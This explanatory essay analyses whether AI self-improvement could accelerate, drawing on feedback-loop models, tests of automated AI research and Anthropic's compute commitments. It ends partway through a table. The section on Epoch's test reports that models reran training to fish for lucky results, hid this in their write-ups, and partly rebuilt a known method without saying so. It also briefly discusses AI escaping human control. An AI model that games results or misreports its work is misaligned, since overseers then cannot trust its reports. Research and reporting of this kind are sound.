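Suppose extra staff and chips improve a company's algorithms by 10%, and each gain improves its AI enough to produce a further gain half as large. The 10% brings another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total approaches 20%. The company ends up improving about twice as fast as it would without AI's help, but it doesn't keep speeding up. If it stopped adding staff and chips, its progress would slow down.

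If each gain led to a slightly larger one, progress would accelerate even without more staff or chips. Whether the speed-up can sustain itself therefore depends on the size of the next gain, and a doubled pace doesn't show how large that gain will be.

### Three links in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues made the best attempt so far to estimate the size of the next gain. They divide the feedback loop into three links and multiply their strengths. The loop can sustain an acceleration if

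*r* × *x* × *s* > 1

- *r* is the return to research, or how much research effort raises algorithmic efficiency.
- *x* is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- *s* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

The older condition, *r* above 1, assumed that AI did all the research, so that doubling efficiency doubled the research effort. The two extra terms allow for a laboratory where people still do much of the work.

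Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling every year. They set *s* at 6.5, based on how much higher models score when trained with more compute. With that value, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The condition then becomes 1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* must be above 0.15, which means one extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

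The speed-up probably didn't sustain itself in 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in their own output. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point, and 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 is about 0.6. The loop therefore had roughly 60% of the strength it needed to sustain itself.

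At that strength, one doubling of efficiency leads to a further gain of 47%, then 24%, then 13%. The gains die out, but together they turn the first doubling into a nearly fivefold improvement. If staff and chips kept growing as before, a loop of strength 0.6 would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. At 0.9, progress would be ten times as fast, which would be alarming even though the loop was still below the threshold.

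Progress below the threshold still depends on more staff and chips, so anything that restricts them slows progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### How much the estimate could move

Cunningham and colleagues call this calibration very rough, and they have almost no direct evidence about *x*. The table shows the results of changing one of their assumptions at a time.

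| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |
| The fourfold gain all came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.1 |
| Researchers' true gain was twofold | 0.3 |
| Efficiency adds half as much to capability | 0.3 |
| Researchers' work is only a third of research effort | 0.2 |

The tenfold figure is an estimate Anson Ho published in 2026 for the whole process of building a model, while the threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training alone. Using the tenfold figure raises *r* to about 2.1, which takes the loop past the threshold, but only if research effort was still growing threefold a year. It may have been growing faster, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. That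 share must have started at 1% or less, and nobody outside the company knows how much research effort the increase added.

The fourfold gain is the most doubtful input. It comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may have overestimated how much AI helped them, as programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point lead is Opus 4.8's. Even if researchers get four times as much done, total research effort rises by less than that, because experiments also need chips. If salaries are a third of the cost of research, as one estimate for training models suggests, a fourfold gain in researchers' output raises research effort by only about 60%.

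These corrections mostly lower the estimate. But an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest point, and Cunningham and colleagues think *x* is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when AI was no use to researchers. If all of AI's help came over the last eight points, *x* is now about 19%, which is above the threshold.

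The value of *s* is the best measured of the three, but it depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability exactly as more compute does. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so they would add less if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason for optimism about progress on fixed chips. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept making their runs larger. An AI with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that get more capability from small runs.

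#### Two other ways to estimate *x*

A company that spends efficiently will spend most on whatever helps its research most, so another way to estimate *x* is from the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. This estimate also depends on how many extra copies of an AI are worth as much as one extra point of capability. Studies from 2023 imply that one point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies.

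Even at 30%, *x* reaches 15% only if a company spends about half of its research budget on running AI. At 15%, the company would have to spend the entire budget that way. No company has published this share, though Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend little on running AI compared with salaries and experiments. If the share were 10%, the strength of the loop would be at most 0.2. This is evidence that the loop is well below the threshold, but the 2023 studies used much older models and different tasks.

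An experiment would be better than either calculation. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the kind that Cunningham and colleagues wanted. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

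If this gain applied to all research, the loop would be above the threshold as long as Fable 5 scored less than about four points above Opus 4.6. It is doubtful that the gain applies that widely, because a program's running time is easy to measure, which suits AI. The 1.8 figure also includes only people's hours, not the cost of running the models. The method is more useful than this first result because METR could repeat it with each new model to see whether the gain per point is growing.

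### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The loop needs AI to get better only at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that affect the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones if, for example, AI learned to optimise software from automatic tests but lacked the data to learn practical work whose results are hard to check. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if each gain in efficiency kept improving them enough, which a data shortage could prevent.

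They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would probably include mathematics, games and most programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems while making slow progress in messier work.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that Epoch AI's index, which supplies two of the three numbers in the calibration, may rise faster than usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff actually do. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on the index.

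A narrow acceleration may become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly improve everything else. A narrow acceleration could also be dangerous even if it stayed narrow. Breaking into a computer is also a task with a clear test of success, and that skill would help an AI escape human control.

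Acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, and AI can improve only the part of the process that accounts for half of that. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total to $55 million, but another tenfold improvement cuts it only to $50.5 million. The loop might be above the threshold during the first improvement and far below it during the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts to start in areas where ideas are cheap to test, such as making finished models run faster. New network designs are much more expensive to test.

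METR found a similar pattern in an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns held up much better as spending rose. An agent whose results level off like this can't keep a self-improvement loop going just by running longer. A more capable agent might start a new spurt of improvement, though, and several spurts in quick succession could be hard to distinguish from an explosion.

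### Crossing the threshold without noticing

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a closely related condition by a different route. It uses a reproduction number, which plays the same part as *k* in Fermi's reactor:

*R* = *χa* ÷ *σ*

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI would raise later research productivity if the company could make full use of it. The fraction *χ* of that gain survives checking, testing and deployment in the next system. The last term, *σ*, is how much harder the improvement makes further progress by using up one of the easier ideas. Improvements multiply when *R* is above 1 and die out when it is below 1.

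For instance, if an improvement could raise research productivity by 3% but makes further progress 2% harder, and half of the benefit survives, *R* is 0.75. If the company then finds a faster way to check its AI's work, so that 80% of the benefit survives, *R* rises to 1.2, which takes the loop past the threshold without a more capable model.

A self-sustaining speed-up would be easy to miss if *R* were only slightly above 1, and the dangerous case is one in which *R* passes 1 unnoticed and keeps rising. If *R* is 1.1 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, its effect grows by at most 21% a year. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is far too imprecise to show a change of that size. If *R* is 2, the effect could quadruple every year, and people would notice fairly soon.

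More chips and staff can speed up progress without changing *R*, so a year of very fast progress doesn't prove that a company has crossed the threshold.

Burtsev simulated several values of *a*, starting from a world without feedback in which AGI takes 24 years and superintelligence another 72. The values are illustrative rather than estimated.

| Scenario | *R* at the start | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
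|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Always below the threshold | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Slightly above it for a time | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Well above it for a time | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Far above it for a time | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the third row, *R* rises a little above 1 and falls back well before AGI arrives. Yet this brief episode, together with the feedback before and after it, shortens the second interval from 72 years to about 12. Feedback affects the second interval much more than the first, so two people could roughly agree on when AGI will arrive but disagree by decades on how long the second interval will last. The size of these effects depends on untested assumptions, including a fixed limit to what the current approach to AI can achieve. In the model, a scientific breakthrough would raise that limit and could push *R* above 1 again.

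Measuring one company at a time may also miss the threshold. Two laboratories with an *R* of 0.7 each could not sustain an acceleration alone. But if each also gained 0.4 from the other's discoveries, through published papers or departing staff, their combined *R* would be 1.1, enough to sustain one together. METR studied only Anthropic, and even perfect data from one company could not rule out a shared acceleration.

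### Tests of unaided research

The loop could cross the threshold while people still choose the research questions, but it would probably be much stronger if AI could do whole projects by itself. Two studies in 2026 tested this directly.

In the first, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method. The standard to match was a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models tested had never seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. To succeed, a model had to think of an idea, write the code, run experiments and beat a strong existing method by as much as the human researchers had.

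OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's result at first looked like 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to have reused existing techniques. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported that Sol did not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but hardly mentioned it in its write-up. Sol left it out altogether. In Burtsev's terms, this lowers *χ*. If people have to check every result for such tricks, they lose much of the time AI saves them.

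The comparison is demanding because Epoch picked a human method already known to work, and most human researchers with the same 3,000 hours would probably have found nothing as good. A fairer test of whether AI can replace a research team would count the failures on both sides. Still, Sol and Fable 5 did not come close to matching the human method, and misleading write-ups would be a problem in any comparison.

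The second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both.

The agents did all of the engineering without help. They failed mostly through poor judgement, which the team identified by reading the agents' logs for more than a hundred hours. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own AI reviewers found serious problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent,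 although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own way of answering the question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's essay about the study, acknowledges that the team's leaders were known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress and says that the team recruited collaborators who didn't all share that view. Some of those collaborators disagreed about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity or because they settled on an approach too early and couldn't make good use of criticism. The second problem sounds easier to fix, perhaps with better software around the same model.

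### Whether newer models would do better

One objection to both studies is that companies had released better models by the time many people read the results. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch finished its write-up, and Epoch tested them too. But both had apparently learned about the human method during training, so the test could no longer show whether they could invent it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, even though they knew about it, which suggests that models still have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

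A fair test needs research the model has never seen, so each new generation of models requires new unpublished papers and new reviewers. Results will usually arrive after a company has started using a better model internally.

METR (2026) had earlier access to a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In observations dated 23 September, METR judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because it performed strongly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The levelling-off that METR had measured with earlier agents may therefore come at a different point with Mythos 5.2. METR was uncertain but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the opportunity to edit METR's text.

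The objection holds for forecasts, because a failure by a model from the summer of 2026 is very weak evidence about what models will do in 2028, especially when OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks in seven months. It's a much weaker reason to think that AI could already do this research in late 2026. The newer model had improved most clearly on checkable tasks, and the agents in the second study could already do the engineering. They lacked judgement about open-ended questions, and there is far less evidence that this is improving rapidly. Both teams plan to repeat their tests, and a series of results would be much more informative than either study alone.

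### Why experts read the same results differently

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system able to build its own successor unaided. *AI as Normal Technology* expects faster progress on narrow tasks, such as making AI systems more efficient, but doesn't expect this to lead to explosive progress. Both forecasts came after AI agents had improved quickly at tasks whose results can be checked.

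*When AI Builds AI*, Toner and colleagues' January 2026 report on their workshop, concluded that experts disagreed largely because they started from different assumptions about how AI research works. New evidence often fits more than one set of assumptions, so it may not change anyone's mind.

Some agents did all of the engineering but got their papers rejected. Someone who thinks research is mostly engineering and persistence will conclude that these agents have learned most of the job and will soon learn the rest, while someone who thinks judgement is a separate ability will conclude that they have learned the easy part. If the next agent gets a paper accepted, the first person will call it the expected trend, and the second may say that the question wasn't open-ended enough.

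Their expectations also overlap for a long time, because progress can be faster for several years whether the loop is approaching the threshold or about to run into a bottleneck.

The two sides disagree about *x*. If research is mostly engineering, each extra point of capability should raise research effort by more than the last. If judgement or compute limits research instead, the gain per point should shrink once AI has taken over the engineering, even while benchmark scores keep rising. Companies could test this with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they have used to train models since 2024, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produced.

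They also suggest the easier method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, and both. If doubling the researchers would achieve little without more compute, millions of AI researchers on the same chips wouldn't achieve much either. The answers might not reach the public, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

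## Compute contracts and calls for a slowdown in late 2026

Anthropic could redact METR's evidence, but it had to tell investors about anything that might seriously hurt its business. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, on 26 October and amended it in November. These documents describe its hopes for AI that builds AI and its hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking governments and rival companies to help slow AI down.

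### Closing the loop

Anthropic uses the phrase "closing the loop" for the point at which AI agents can build and train new models themselves. In June it wrote that Claude might then be "continuously improved by Claude itself". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that closing the loop was now the core of the business plan. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

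In 2023 Anthropic suggested to investors that whoever built the best models might get too far ahead to catch. By 2026 it was warning them that it could be the one left behind. If a lead can become that large, a company that stops short of self-improvement on its own will lose to those that continue.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

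Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was still playing down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated misalignment as an ordinary technical problem. But the length of the list of risks is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. Companies have a legal reason to disclose any risk they can think of, since investors can sue over the ones they leave out.

The changes between versions are more informative. On 2 November Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, and said that no current model had met that definition. Three days later, METR published its estimate of a doubled pace.

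Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to notice some large speed-ups in its research when they happened, and that it might miss others. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), noted that sceptics would call the new text advertising, since a prospectus is also a sales document. Advertising could explain the claim that a threshold is near, but it doesn't explain the admission well, because a company gains little by telling investors that it can't reliably tell how fast its research is moving.

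*Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive generations of models without meaningful human supervision, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control, but gave no date.

A company can close the self-improvement loop and still supervise it, but human review slows the loop down. Anthropic has therefore told investors both that it needs self-improvement to compete and that it will hold it back. Whether it can do both depends on how much its rivals hold back.

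### What the totals include

In the autumn of 2026, news reports gave very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. In September Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus that gave a total of $518 billion, and KSL carried the story as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Based on the public version a month later, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave a total of as much as $750 billion. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a still higher figure from the amendment of 10 November.

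| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | KSL | Deals with six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, and $125–150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud computing, plus leases on chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rounded total for all compute commitments in the October prospectus |
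| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, as of 10 November |

Of the $518 billion, Anthropic had promised at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, and owed about $161.2 billion on equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom. These four add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% either couldn't be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for chips belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, which Anthropic could mostly cancel with 90 days' notice, and more than $20 billion for computing capacity from the chip company AMD.

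Much of the later increase comes from counting more kinds of contract. For example, Anthropic had started leasing chips in data centres that partners will run for it, at a rent of $125.2 billion over five years. But some of the increase is new spending with the same suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by early November Google's minimum had risen to $121.3 billion and Microsoft's to $44.9 billion. The ceiling on the deals with Musk's companies had reached $120.5 billion.

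The contracts last from one to 20 years. The Google agreement runs until July 2033 and the Amazon one until April 2036. Of the $900.9 billion total, Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the year after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion, about half, by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

### Fixed bills and free customers

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion, according to the amended prospectus, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

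At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, slightly less than its compute contracts cost over the next twelve months. After that, payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in a little more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio, it would need revenue of about $235 billion a year, or 3.5 times the current rate. Anthropic has just grown by more than that, twelvefold, but it told investors to expect slower growth.

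In June, Anthropic's customers had firmly committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly one cent for each dollar that Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little notice.

Anthropic still has good reasons to sign long contracts. In the third quarter it used $5 billion of compute under short-term deals, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. The short-term deals were one of the main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while too much might leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. He said the company planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile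 so that it could meet its obligations even if demand was lower than expected.

Anthropic isn't about to run out of money either. Its prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but The Register, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*, explained that $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising value. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

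Anthropic uses most of its computing to build models. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A slowdown in research would therefore affect most of its computing, even if it kept every customer.

### The share sale, OpenAI and Recursive

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but sold 980 million at $83, for about $81 billion. The Associated Press called the offering the largest initial public offering on record and reported that the first day's trading valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Even if all of the $81 billion went to Anthropic and none to existing shareholders selling stock, it would pay for only about fourteen months of compute at next year's rate.

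OpenAI is in a tighter financial position. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, little changed in two months. The Next Web put the company's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. If the $1.4 trillion plan that Sam Altman described in 2025 still stands, it averages $175 billion a year, or 3.5 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, down from almost nine times when he announced it.

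Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI doesn't. According to Axios, the $70 billion figure that circulated for OpenAI in September came from counting those sales the way Anthropic does.

Recursive, a much smaller company valued at $4.65 billion, exists to build self-improving AI. Its chief executive rejects the catastrophe scenarios, which shows that someone can pursue self-improving AI without expecting it to escape human control.

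### The calls for a slowdown

Anthropic filed its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June. Three days later, its report *When AI builds itself* urged the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The Miami Herald pointed out that this timing makes the warning harder for investors to interpret. The warning could be a sincere request or a way of telling them how powerful the product is about to become.

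The next call came on 28 July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a more modest request than a pause, because the tools would give governments a way to slow development if they later decided to.

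On 12 September Amodei went further and asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani report. He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios.

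All of these people ran companies that could have slowed down on their own. Anthropic's older safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic changed this policy in 2026, arguing that some of the old commitments made sense only if other developers made them too. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

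In November Amodei set out the legislation he wanted in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

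Several Californian nonprofits went further that month and sued the leading developers. EconoTimes reports that the nonprofits asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI from autonomously carrying out or directing research into such systems.

### How a 90-day wait would work

The 90-day wait is the proposal aimed most directly at self-improvement, and it would matter more the faster AI could build its successors. If each generation takes six months to build, the wait lengthens the cycle to nine months, so generations arrive two-thirds as often. If AI gets good enough to build its successor in one month, the wait lengthens the cycle to four months, so generations arrive a quarter as often.

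The law would also rule out the mathematical kind of explosion by requiring at least 90 days between generations. The fast scenarios have no such minimum. If the first generation takes six months, the second three, the third a month and a half, and so on, ten generations take just under a year. With a 90-day wait between each and the next, they would take more than three years.

This is an upper limit on the effect, because only the new model would have to wait. Researchers could keep using the previous one, which in a fast takeoff would be extremely capable. A company might also split one large step into several small ones, none of which counted as "much stronger". Regulators would need to measure the size of each step, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this would be hard.

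The 90 days would not help much either unless people used them well. Three months of testing might show whether ambiguous signs of misalignment, like those in *AI 2027*, were real, though perhaps not if the model hid its intentions well.

### The "regulatory capture" objection

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain, often by burdening small competitors more than large ones. Risk assessments and resident evaluators might be a serious expense for a new competitor, while a company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily pay for them.

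This objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Amodei aimed the rules at developers of the most advanced models, who need billions of dollars for compute before they need to pay for an assessment. The wait would most hurt the company whose AI was improving fastest, and METR's evidence suggests Anthropic's was improving quickly. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to volunteer for a rule that lets its rivals catch up by 90 days at a time.

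An industry-wide slowdown could still suit Anthropic for a different reason. If every developer has to slow down, customers have less reason to switch, and revenue from existing models becomes more secure, which a company with enormous fixed bills would value. The proposal therefore doesn't show whether Amodei was mainly worried about losing control of AI or about losing customers, since he would probably make it in either case.

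An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese companies, whose best models were about seven months behind American ones when Kokotajlo's team compared them. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed while American companies made no progress during each wait, three 90-day waits would use up that lead. American companies would make some progress, but the risk of losing the lead is still a strong reason for the international effort that the July letter asked for.

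### What a pause would cost

Anthropic's payments over the next year average about $194 million a day, so about $17 billion would come due during a 90-day pause. But Anthropic owes this money whether it pauses or not, so by pausing it would lose only what it could have earned or learned from the chips in that time.

A short wait looks affordable. If research used four-fifths of the chips, matching its share of computing costs in the first half of 2026, and all of it stopped for 90 days, around $14 billion of computing would sit idle, compared with about $131 billion in the bank before the share sale. Amodei's proposal would cost much less, because Anthropic could still use the chips for customers, safety work or experiments run by its previous model. It could also let some of its expensive short-term deals expire.

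A longer pause by one company alone is much more dangerous for that company. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 billion and spends $50 billion on compute. If it pauses and loses a fifth of its customers, its revenue falls to $80 billion. If it can cut its compute spending in proportion, it has $40 billion left, which is $10 billion less than before. If it has to pay for all of the compute anyway, it has $30 billion left, so the drop is twice as large.

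Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and some of its financing makes slow growth even more expensive. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The Broadcom notes let Anthropic defer rent on its chips, but the unpaid interest compounds at 9% a year. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, each year it delayed repayment would add at least $3.8 billion in interest.

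Anthropic's bills will also rise with time, because it pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, and many of the data centres are still unfinished. By the end of the decade, at an average of $117 billion a year, about $29 billion of payments would fall due during the same 90-day pause. Pausing alone would therefore be cheaper for Anthropic if it did so early, when the evidence of danger is also likely to be weakest.

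Anthropic's shareholders would have trouble stopping a slowdown. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint most of the board. These arrangements could protect a decision to give up profit for safety, but suppliers can still demand payment however the board votes.

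Three of those suppliers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also build rival models and own shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic paused alone and needed fewer chips, the suppliers could use the spare capacity for their own research, which Anthropic's fixed payments would help fund. An agreement covering all of these companies would remove that problem, and customers who wanted a better model would have nowhere else to find one. The fixed payments would remain, but each company would be much less likely to lose the revenue it needs to make them.

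## Whether the spending shows belief in an explosion

Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $900 billion, and OpenAI has talked of spending $1.4 trillion. A company's contracts are only evidence that it expects AI to start improving itself if companies without that expectation would have been much less likely to sign them. Some people think sums this large meet that test, because they believe nobody would spend so much without expecting self-improvement.

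How strongly spending suggests that a company's leaders expect an explosion depends on how well other explanations account for it. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance that the leaders expect one, and then they sign a certain contract. If leaders who expect an explosion would sign it 90% of the time and other leaders would sign it 60% of the time, the observer's estimate should rise to about 27%. If other leaders would sign it only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 69%.

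### Five explanations

| Why a company might spend | What this predicts that the other explanations don't |
|---|---|
| It expects an explosion | It moves compute from customers and human researchers to automated research, and keeps buying when sales slow |
| Customers want more AI | Its orders follow its sales, up and down |
| It fears falling behind | It would buy less if it could be sure its rivals would too |
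| It wants to keep its options open | It pays extra for contracts it can cancel |
| It wants to impress investors | It announces much more than it has to pay, and makes its boldest claims while raising money |

A company can have several of these motives at once, and some of the predictions are hard to check. For instance, Anthropic's quarterly sales growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, yet by November its minimum payments to Google and Microsoft were about $24 billion higher than in its draft prospectus. The increase seems to fit a belief in an explosion, but with sales still growing that fast, a company that cared only about customers might have ordered more as well.

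Anthropic's position is that it would slow down with the whole industry but not alone. This fits a fear of falling behind, but leaders who expected a dangerous explosion would probably say the same, so it does little to show which explanation is right.

The contract terms are better evidence of whether companies are keeping their options open. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for a data centre near Memphis, and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. A company that wanted to keep its options open would pay extra for the right to leave early, but Anthropic may also have paid extra because the data centre already existed and it needed chips quickly.

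But Anthropic can't cancel most of its contracts. A company that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them is mostly betting that it will use them, though Anthropic might still have bought some of that capacity just in case.

### How fast the companies would have to grow

Spread evenly over ten years, the $518 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus comes to $52 billion a year, and an $800 billion total comes to $80 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so on this arithmetic the company already seems able to afford the smaller annual amount and most of the larger one.

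The real schedule is harder to meet, because EconoTimes's figures for the $900.9 billion total work out at about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and then only about $30 billion a year until 2045. AI companies also have to pay for staff and other expenses, so the next table assumes that a company needs two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute, close to Anthropic's ratio in the second quarter, and has three years to reach that revenue.

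| Payments | Cost per year | Revenue needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
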